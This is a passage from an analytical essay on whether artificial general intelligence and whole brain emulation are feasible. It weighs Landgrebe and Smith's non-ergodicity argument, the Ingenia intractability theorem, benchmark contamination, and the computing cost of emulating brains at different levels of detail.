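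Over many rounds, a player wins about half the time. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical factor for one round is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. After a hundred rounds, the players' average wealth would be about £13,000, but the typical player would have about 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference, and only about one player in seven finishes ahead. The average over all players is therefore a very poor guide to any one player's prospects.

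### From the gamble to the missing model

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning program adjusts a model $f$ to make its average error on $n$ examples small:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Each $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct output, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y_i$. The developers want a small error on future cases. The error on the examples is a good guide to that future error if the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the two never share a distribution, because human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic. No sample of past behaviour would then be adequate, and success in training would not guarantee good performance afterwards.

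The gamble shows a gap in this argument. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the odds and the two factors never change. A program given data from a few thousand rounds could estimate them, then calculate the probability of every possible result after a hundred more. So a process can be non-ergodic even if its future comes from the same distribution as its past and it is not hard to model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone does not make those systems impossible to model. The argument must then depend on other features of complex systems, for which they offer no comparable mathematics.

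Changes in the environment are a real difficulty for machine learning, but the lack of a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. People also have only the past to learn from. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no mathematical guarantee of coping with the traffic in Lisbon, but most such drivers manage. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is the human brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and if they are right, at least one physical system, the brain, has that ability.

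Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains are intelligent without running a mathematical model, whereas computers can only run such models. That answer would be decisive if what brains do were uncomputable. But they conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of complex systems such as people because nobody can construct an adequate model for the program to run.

### Computable but unobtainable

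They think modern physics does not support Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and they call the principle a conjecture. But they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They object that nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions. Simulating a brain from basic physics, for example, would require the initial quantum state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

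Landgrebe and Smith make a similar reply to people who defend AGI with the universal approximation theorems. These theorems show that a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function as closely as you like over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that training might still never find the right network. They also object that the theorems apply only to a fixed function, while a person's responses change. This objection is less convincing, because a fixed function can take a person's history as part of its input. Language models do something like this when they process a whole conversation before producing the next reply.

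In the terms used here, Landgrebe and Smith deny that AGI is technically feasible and predict that it never will be. They call the problem "in-practice unobtainability". They also call AGI mathematically impossible and, as Rapaport notes, compare it in their book to a perpetual motion machine, which would make it infeasible in principle. But the laws of physics would rule out perpetual motion even if engineers knew everything about the machine, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's obstacle would disappear for anyone who had the right equations and data. Their argument is not mainly about tractability either, since they say it does not depend on computing speed or hardware.

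The demand for the state of every particle is a partial exception, since measuring every particle might require more resources than are available or be physically impossible. But this matters only if AGI requires such a measurement. Even whole brain emulation would not need it if a coarser level of detail were enough.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. The same is true of a person, who lives one life and is often surprised by what happens. If the simulation received the inputs the person would have received and responded as the person would have, it would be just as intelligent.

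### From "no known method" to "no method"

Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason to think that the model will stay out of reach for ever. Rapaport finds that their case usually has the following form, which he first identified in their work on conversation:

1. A computer would have to do certain very difficult things to converse as people do.
2. These are all the mathematical and computational methods currently known for such problems.
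3. None of them can do the job.
4. Therefore nobody can get a computer to do it.

Rapaport is willing to accept the first three steps, but the fourth follows only if no other methods are possible. He finds little support for that premise in the book beyond its citation of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover. Rapaport also points out that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook on complex systems that describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

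Smith himself has made the claim sound more like a forecast. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes him as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He added, "We are not holding our breath." This is a reasonable opinion about how likely such a revolution is, whereas a proof of impossibility, such as the one for the halting problem, would rule it out.

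Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI doesn't require the model that Landgrebe and Smith say is unobtainable. In their book, they argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software, accurately enough to predict its behaviour. Rapaport compares this to arguing that people cannot reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. An AGI has to perform within the range of human ability, but it may use methods that no human does.

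The model can also be imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only a mathematical proof can give, but human drivers do not have it. Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A full description of every atom of gas in a hot-air balloon would contain far more information than the pilot has, but most of it would only get in the way of flying. On this view, an agent has to leave things out of its model of the world to act at all.

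This reply is a strong objection to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it. Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that statistical learning from data would be enough, and expected that researchers would have to combine it with other methods, such as explicit rules for common-sense reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith could be right about many of the weaknesses of particular techniques even though their general conclusion does not follow.

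Their record on particular techniques is mixed, however. In the 2022 book, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They expected programs to ask a routine question in response to an urgent cry for help, or to miss a pun. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately in conversation, although he denied that it understood what it wrote. This matters because the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

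### The Ingenia theorem

A proof that no learning method can work would close the gap that Rapaport found, since it would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They assume that human thinking is computation, so at least one suitable algorithm exists. They also give her perfect data, free of errors and bias, and let her use any machine learning method, present or future.

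They call her task AI-by-Learning. She receives a size limit $K$ and a way of drawing samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She must find a program $L_A$, no longer than $K$, for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

and her method must succeed in this with probability at least $\delta(n)$. The symbols have the following meanings:

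- $s$ is a situation, written as a string of $n$ binary digits, so $n$ measures how complex the situations are.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pairs, each made up of a situation and something that a human might do in it. $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the version for situations of size $n$.
- $A(s)$ is what the algorithm does in situation $s$.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that humans might display in situation $s$. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
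- $\epsilon(n)$ is how much better than chance the algorithm must do. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be small, provided that for large $n$ they are at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed number $d$.

This is a very low standard. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours were human-like, random choice would succeed 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's algorithm would only have to do slightly better.

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in an amount of time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples of binary strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which.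 This sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues derive its intractability from a result that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022. They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and apply the method to them.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
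4. If that program clearly does better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

(The last step also needs the assumption that problems of this type, known as NP-hard, have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

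Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building a human-like mind is "possible in principle but provably infeasible", and that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". They accept that the algorithm exists but deny that the problem of finding it is tractable, arguing that nobody could do so with the resources available. If they are right, this obstacle is much more serious than the one Landgrebe and Smith describe, because no new idea in machine learning could remove it.

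### Whose behaviour is hard to learn?

The flaw is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. A method that is excellent at learning human behaviour might be useless for learning arbitrary labels. Such a method would solve Dr Ingenia's problem but would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

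Van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ both for any distribution from which a fast program could draw samples and for the distribution of human behaviour. Their proof works only with the first meaning, which makes AI-by-Learning the problem of learning any such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. The theorem does not apply to learning the distribution of human behaviour, which is the problem that matters for AGI.

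Guerzhoy applies the argument to image recognition instead of human behaviour to show that it must contain an error. The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, yet neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. It would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures into light and dark ones.

Machines can learn these tasks because the data have structure. Natural images contain regular patterns, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to images. A method with the right bias can therefore learn one kind of data quickly, even though no method can learn every kind.

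One possible repair to the proof starts from the fact that people can follow procedures with pencil and paper. Some procedures, such as those used in cryptography, produce outputs that nobody can predict from examples, so if human behaviour includes arbitrary procedures, some of it might be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Some behaviour would remain unpredictable, such as the messages that a person encrypts with a secret key. But failing to guess the key is not a sign of low intelligence, since other people can't guess it either.

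Guerzhoy shows that the Ingenia theorem leaves open whether machines can learn to be generally intelligent, but he does not claim to have proved that they can. To prove that they cannot, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Nobody has done the first part, and Rapaport raised the same difficulty about proving that cognition is uncomputable.

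Evidence from language models also counts against applying the theorem to real human behaviour. These models learn from human writing, and they predict the next word of a new passage far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues expect such likeness to disappear under rigorous testing, and they tell anyone impressed by an AI's human-likeness that "you are not testing it critically enough". But if every apparent success were a sign of a weak test, no result could count against their view. Careful tests have exposed many differences between machines and people, but the theorem's standard is only a small improvement on chance, which an AI can meet despite those differences.

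Even a valid theorem about imitation would not rule out other routes to AGI. A machine can learn from checking its own answers as well as from human examples. Whole brain emulation would start from a scan of a brain rather than infer an algorithm from behaviour.

### What benchmark scores show

People who think AGI is possible often cite test results instead of addressing the theory. They argue that general intelligence can hardly be impossible if AI systems keep getting better at coding, reasoning and answering expert questions. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores are unreliable, and some of their evidence for this is good.

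One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign of contamination (test questions or answers in the training data). On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code to prevent this, leading models scored only about 23% at first.

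Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a question and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all circumstances, so researchers can seldom rule it out.

Developers can also improve their scores without improving their models much. Landgrebe and Smith say that companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. AI models used as graders tend to prefer long answers and can be swayed by citations and formatting. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

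These findings are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores and to discount high scores on old public tests, but they are weaker evidence that the abilities are missing. Some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's staff chose the 138 problems from those the model kept failing, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set may be much lower. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, which explains part of the drop in scores. If its private code was never in the training data, contamination cannot explain the 23% that the models solved.

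Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models continue to make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that continued testing on new material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text that were not in their training data.

Open problems in mathematics come close to such a test. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been in the training data before one existed, and a program can check every step of a proof regardless of how fluently it is written. The AI proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated 9 October, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but it discusses only benchmarks. They could reply that mathematics is a logic system with strict rules, and that success there shows little about messy, changing environments.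 That would be a fair limit on what the proofs show, but it would narrow the prediction, which covered any text missing from the training data. The rules of logic also determine only whether a finished proof is correct, not how to find it.

The evidence from messier work is more mixed. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-generated code often ignores the larger system around it, and they blame this for costly maintenance and for outages such as those at Amazon in March 2026. But in the same discussion they call language models very effective for software engineering when people review their output carefully. Human programmers also have their code reviewed, and the need for review is a limitation of present systems, so it bears on near-term feasibility.

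Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much of human intelligence is practical and operates below the level of consciousness, so no training data for it could ever exist. Neither benchmarks nor proofs address this argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar objection to the AI of his day, which followed explicit rules, and Rapaport thinks Dreyfus was partly right about those methods. But Rapaport adds that neural networks have since gone a long way towards modelling knowledge that people have but cannot easily put into words. For example, most speakers cannot state the rules of grammar they follow, but language models have learned most of those rules from what people wrote. Physical skills leave fewer written traces, so a machine would probably have to learn many of them by practising, as children do.

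## How much of a brain would have to be copied

Whole brain emulation would not have to learn intelligence from examples. But nobody can scan everything in a brain, and any practical model has to leave something out. Whether emulation is feasible depends largely on how much it can leave out.

Scale separation would make this possible. When processes differ enough in size or speed, a model of the larger or slower ones can ignore the rest and still be accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Its atoms interact with light in complicated ways, but a few equations for the whole beam predict its behaviour. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, eddies of every size affect one another, so nobody can predict the exact flow without simulating the smallest eddies.

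If the brain is like a turbulent fluid in this respect, a simplified model might soon behave in ways the original brain never would have. The only safe course would then be to simulate every particle, which might be feasible in principle but not tractable.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so very small disturbances in a brain can grow into differences in behaviour. This would be a problem for models too coarse to include every neuron. A model that includes every neuron would face a similar problem only if single molecules regularly had such effects and those effects were more than noise.

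### The candidate levels

The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. They run from abstract modules of the mind down to quantum states. Modelling a brain at a lower level generally requires less theory about what the parts are for, but much more data and computing power.

The simplest thing somebody might hope to copy is the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. An anatomical map doesn't include how each neuron responds to its inputs or how strongly each connection acts, so a modeller has to add rules for both before the model can run.

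A spiking model (level 4) adds them in a simple form. Each model neuron sums its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and each synapse, the junction between two neurons, has a strength that can change. The roadmap cites a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich in which his own model reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing, using 13 arithmetic operations per millisecond. The standard biophysical model, named after Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, reproduces 19 and uses 1,200 operations. This suggests that a model can leave out much of the biophysics without changing the pattern of firing, although the comparison ignores the neuron's branches and synapses.

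A spiking model might also miss some memories. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* questions the usual view that the brain stores memories in its synapses. It draws on Gallistel and King's argument that the brain must have a memory it can write to and read from, like the tape of a Turing machine. If that memory consists of molecules inside the cells, a model of spikes and synapses could behave like a person but lack the memories of the person who was copied.

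Levels 5 and 6 describe the inside of the neuron. The modeller divides each cell into compartments small enough that the voltage is nearly uniform within each, and tracks the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, including neuromodulators, which alter how neurons respond to signals. Researchers knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and some spread through the fluid between cells to neurons that have no synapse with the source. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also respond to these chemicals and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Including glia in detail would multiply the storage by at least ten, but computing would increase much less because glia change over seconds.

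Concentrations are averages, which can be misleading when there are few molecules. Parts of a synapse contain so few that one chance collision can affect what happens next. Levels 7 to 9 therefore add the amounts, states and positions of proteins, as well as gene activity, which is needed for long-term changes in neurons. Level 10 tracks every molecule.

The last level consists of quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects matter to the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. They cite calculations that a superposition in a neuron would last at most $10^{-13}$ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect the neuron's signals. If thought did use one quantum bit in each of the brain's microtubules, emulating it would take a quantum computer with roughly $10^{16}$ quantum bits.

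In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Such a poll, taken among people interested enough to attend, is weak evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details are necessary central and unresolved.

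### What each level would demand of a computer

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to run a human brain in real time. The table gives the earliest years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power. For the first year, they assumed that supercomputers would keep improving as they had until 2008, and for the second, they assumed the slower trend in ordinary computers. For a project with a billion dollars, they subtracted 11 years from the first and 19 from the second.

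| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year (2008 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | $10^{15}$ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2044 or 2087 |
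| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | $10^{7}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | $10^{8}$ | $10^{27}$ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of complexes in the cell | $10^{9}$ | $10^{30}$ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Every molecule | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ | 2111 or 2201 |

They gave no figures for the quantum level. Each processing estimate is a product of three rough guesses: the number of things to update, the operations each update takes and the number of updates per second. For level 5 the product is

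$$10^{15} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{4} = 10^{22}$$

The fastest computer in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking was LineShine, in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), it reached 2.198 exaflops, or $2.198 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, on the main test. Dividing the demands of levels 4 and 5 by this speed gives

$$\frac{10^{18}}{2.198 \times 10^{18}} \approx 0.45 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{22}}{2.198 \times 10^{18}} \approx 4{,}550$$

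In theory, less than half of LineShine could run a spiking model of a human brain in real time. At level 5, the same machine would take about 76 minutes to simulate each second of brain activity, or twelve and a half years to simulate a day.

The result for level 4 is probably too optimistic. If each of the brain's $10^{15}$ connections needs ten operations a thousand times a second, as the roadmap assumes, the total is $10^{19}$ operations a second, ten times the roadmap's figure. LineShine would then run more than four times slower than the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data, rather than raw speed, are now the chief hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. On a second test, which depends much more on moving data, LineShine reached only 22 petaflops, or 1% of its headline speed.

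The world's installed AI chips together have more computing power than any one supercomputer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they equal more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to *全CPU架构,中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the low precision common in AI, so together the chips could perform about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$. That is roughly what level 5 requires, if they could all work on one problem without waste. Levels 4 and 5 therefore look tractable, although level 5 is far beyond any likely budget today.

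Simulating every molecule in a brain for one second of activity would take LineShine about $10^{17}$ years, ten million times the age of the universe. Faster chips alone would not fix this, because erasing a binary digit at room temperature uses at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If every operation erased one digit, level 10 would need about 170,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers that avoid erasing information might get around this limit, but nobody has built one on anything like the scale needed.

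The earlier dates in the table were too optimistic. A million dollars could not buy a computer fast enough for level 4 in 2019, and it still can't. The roadmap gives a speed of 1.7 petaflops for Roadrunner, a leading supercomputer of 2008, so LineShine is about 1,300 times faster. Under the trend in supercomputer power that Sandberg and Bostrom reported, the gain would have been more than 40,000 times.

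### Is the wiring enough?

Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that a Turing machine could compute everything neurons do. He also thinks mapping all the connections in a brain is an extremely difficult but feasible engineering task. But he doubts whether the map would contain enough information to reproduce a mind.

He points out that a connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other neuromodulators, which can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. A connectome also omits hormones such as testosterone. He quotes two neuroscientists sympathetic to connectomics as saying that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations "probably without any modification to the connectome". Two people with identical wiring could therefore be in different psychological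 states.

This leads Mandelbaum to a dilemma. Consciousness may depend on our particular biology, in which case copying the brain's organisation in another material would not reproduce it. Or the organisation that matters may lie below the level of the neuron, a view he calls subneural functionalism. A functionalist can accept the second option, but Mandelbaum thinks it ruins the case for emulation as a shortcut, because the finer the detail, the more we would have to know and upload. If emulation required copying every molecule, he thinks it would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term, and possibly intractable.

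His argument is convincing against uploading the wiring alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. They wrote that modelling all the neuromodulators' interactions is probably crucial, and their level 6 includes the concentrations of such chemicals. In Mandelbaum's terms, they were already subneural functionalists. Most of their levels lie between the neuron and the individual molecule, so evidence that chemistry matters doesn't show that an upload must track every molecule. Doing so would take $10^{18}$ times as much computing as tracking concentrations, by the roadmap's figures.

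Mandelbaum also says that subneural functionalism conflicts with non-organicism, the assumption that emulation needs no theory of the whole brain. He is right that a more detailed model needs more data, but it needs no more theory of the whole brain than a less detailed one does.

He also worries about motivation. If desires depend on feelings, and feelings depend on chemistry that the connectome omits, an upload might want nothing and therefore do nothing. This is another reason to include the chemistry. A model that reproduced dopamine's effects on every circuit would also reproduce its effects on what the person pursues, whether or not the model felt anything.

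These replies do not refute the practical part of his objection. To model a neuromodulator's effects, researchers must know which receptors and ion channels each neuron has. Electron microscopes, which produce most of today's detailed maps, show shapes well but reveal very little about molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a newer technique that swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, while preserving labels on chosen molecules. So the lack of chemical detail in present maps counts against near-term feasibility, but it would count against technical feasibility only if no known technique could be extended to supply that detail.

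Piccinini is more pessimistic. "The Myth of Mind Uploading" (in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, 2021) rejects three assumptions behind uploading. One is that people can construct realistic simulations of human brains, which he calls implausible. The others concern consciousness and survival. Calling such simulations implausible is weaker than calling them impossible. If a computer ran a brain model too crude to be realistic, that would confirm his doubt without showing that a better model could not exist. Because his claim is about what people can construct, it bears on technical feasibility and perhaps tractability.

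### Software without a programmer

Other critics deny that a brain has software separable from its hardware. The physicist Richard Jones argues this in *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014) by comparing a brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, but engineers can predict exactly what each will do because they designed its circuits so that small physical differences never turn a 0 into a 1. This is why one computer can emulate another. Brains evolved without any such design, as one of Bryan Caplan's readers also pointed out. In a brain, signals constantly alter the physical structure that carries them by strengthening some synapses and weakening others.

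Jones concludes that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. A protein can act as a logic gate, doing its job only when certain other molecules attach to it. An amoeba has no neurons, but it uses networks of such proteins to move towards food. Our neurons still work the same way. Jones therefore argues that a true simulation of a brain would have to include individual molecules, and that no foreseeable computer could run it.

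Clean breaks between levels can occur without a designer, so the brain could have one even though nobody designed it. The pressure of a gas, for example, depends on the average motion of its molecules, and nobody has to follow each one to calculate it. Something similar might be true of a neuron, whose firing is all or nothing and isn't disrupted by a good deal of molecular jostling. The brain's dependence on molecules doesn't settle the matter either, since a phone depends on electrons and engineers still ignore individual electrons when they emulate one. Jones needs to show that averages over molecules are not good enough, and his examples don't establish that.

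The computer would simulate the brain's hardware, including how activity changes it, so emulation also doesn't depend on finding a program in the brain. Models of learning already simulate such changes in a simple way, by adjusting the strength of each synapse as the simulation runs. If single chance events in a synapse matter, the emulation can include random events with the same probabilities.

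Even if brains are analogue, that would prevent a digital computer from copying them only if they used infinitely precise quantities, which seems very unlikely in noisy tissue. People often raise this objection because analogue quantities vary continuously, whereas computers use separate digits. Turing (1950) accepted the difference but argued that a questioner could hardly detect it. A digital computer imitating a slightly inexact analogue calculating machine could, when asked for the value of $\pi$, choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, favouring the middle value. Sandberg and Bostrom add that each extra binary digit halves the rounding error, which soon becomes smaller than the brain's own noise.

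Jones makes one argument about principle. He traces the randomness of molecules to quantum fluctuations, and combines this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's speculation that some events are so unpredictable that even their probabilities are unknowable. If such events affected our decisions, a random number generator could not stand in for them. Jones concludes this "only very tentatively". He is much surer that nobody now alive will be uploaded, which is a claim about the coming decades.

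Part of his reason is that mapping the wiring kills the brain, which ends its electrical activity. That loss may matter less than it seems, since some people have recovered after nearly drowning in very cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped for a time. An emulation that started from the structure alone might lose the last thoughts before the scan but keep older memories. A harder problem is that each synapse has its own settings, which nobody can measure across a whole living brain, so researchers would have to work them out from the scan.

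### Turing's wager

It may not be possible to work out what a brain does by observing it only from the outside. In the same 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time limit.

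The arithmetic supports him, since there are $10^{16}$ possible inputs and, at two seconds each, an observer could try only about one in 600,000 of them in a thousand years. Guessing the program would not help either. Even if a unit of storage held just one binary digit, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible contents, or about $10^{301}$. An observer could rule out most of them only by finding a pattern in the replies, and it is easy to write a program whose replies show none.

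Turing was defending machine minds when he wrote this. Some people argued that humans cannot be machines because nobody can list the rules that govern their behaviour. He replied that we can never be sure we have searched enough for such rules, and his program showed how a machine could follow definite rules that no observer would discover.

Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, use the example to warn neuroscientists. A brain receives tens of thousands of sensory inputs and does far more complicated things with them than Turing's program did, so finding its equations should take much longer. They stress that this makes a mathematical model of the brain slow, but not impossible, to find. The wager is thus about whether one particular method is tractable.

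Scanning is a different method. Somebody who could read the Manchester computer's storage could copy all 1,000 units and run Turing's program elsewhere. Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements inside a machine narrow the search, but they remain pessimistic because the number of possible equations is still vast and nobody has an equation for things like morality or consciousness. But an emulation doesn't need an equation for morality, just as copying Turing's program doesn't require knowing what it calculates.

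Copying a computer's storage is useful only if you know how the machine reads it. Similarly, a brain scan shows the shape of a synapse but not how it responds, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. Recordings of a living brain help, but many different settings of a model often fit the same recording equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and observing the effects, which reveals causes that passive observation can miss. Because neurons and synapses come in types, researchers can also study samples of each type and apply what they learn to the rest.

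So the wager as Turing set it doesn't apply to scanning, but nobody yet has a reliable method for inferring a synapse's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Until someone does, human brain emulation is not technically feasible. The wager still fully applies to reconstructive uploading, which has only the person's words and actions to work from.

### Finding the right level

Only experiments can show whether a model of the brain can leave out everything below a certain scale and still behave the same, and what that scale is. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then simplifying it step by step to see when its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, and recording each animal's brain activity, wiring and molecules together. Such combined records are still extremely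 rare.

These experiments could provide stronger evidence for emulation than against it. If a spiking model of a fly kept behaving like that particular fly in new situations, that would be strong evidence that flies have scale separation at that level, though human brains might still need more detail. If the model failed, the cause might be a missing chemical, a bad scan or a wrong rule for one type of synapse. Researchers would have to rule out all of these, and then try several finer levels, before concluding that they couldn't safely leave anything out.

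## What brain emulation has achieved and what a human one would need

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, not even a worm's. To build one, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that they can test against the living animal. All of these are harder to produce for bigger brains. The table shows how far researchers have got with five animals, and most of its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

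| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several worms | About 150 | 136 detailed neurons in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain (2024), then brain and nerve cord (2026) | Most of the brain, but too coarsely to separate every cell | 127,400 simple neurons with mapped wiring |
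| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections unfinished in 2025 | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second | 3,000 neurons of the brainstem with mapped wiring |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | Up to 1 million, twice a second | 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex with estimated wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (under a millionth) | About 100 with a single probe | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

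The human model is by far the largest but is based on the least data, so a model's size is a poor guide to how closely it resembles a brain.

### The roundworm

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first complete connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one to the next with coloured pens. The work took 15 years. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly from one cell to another.

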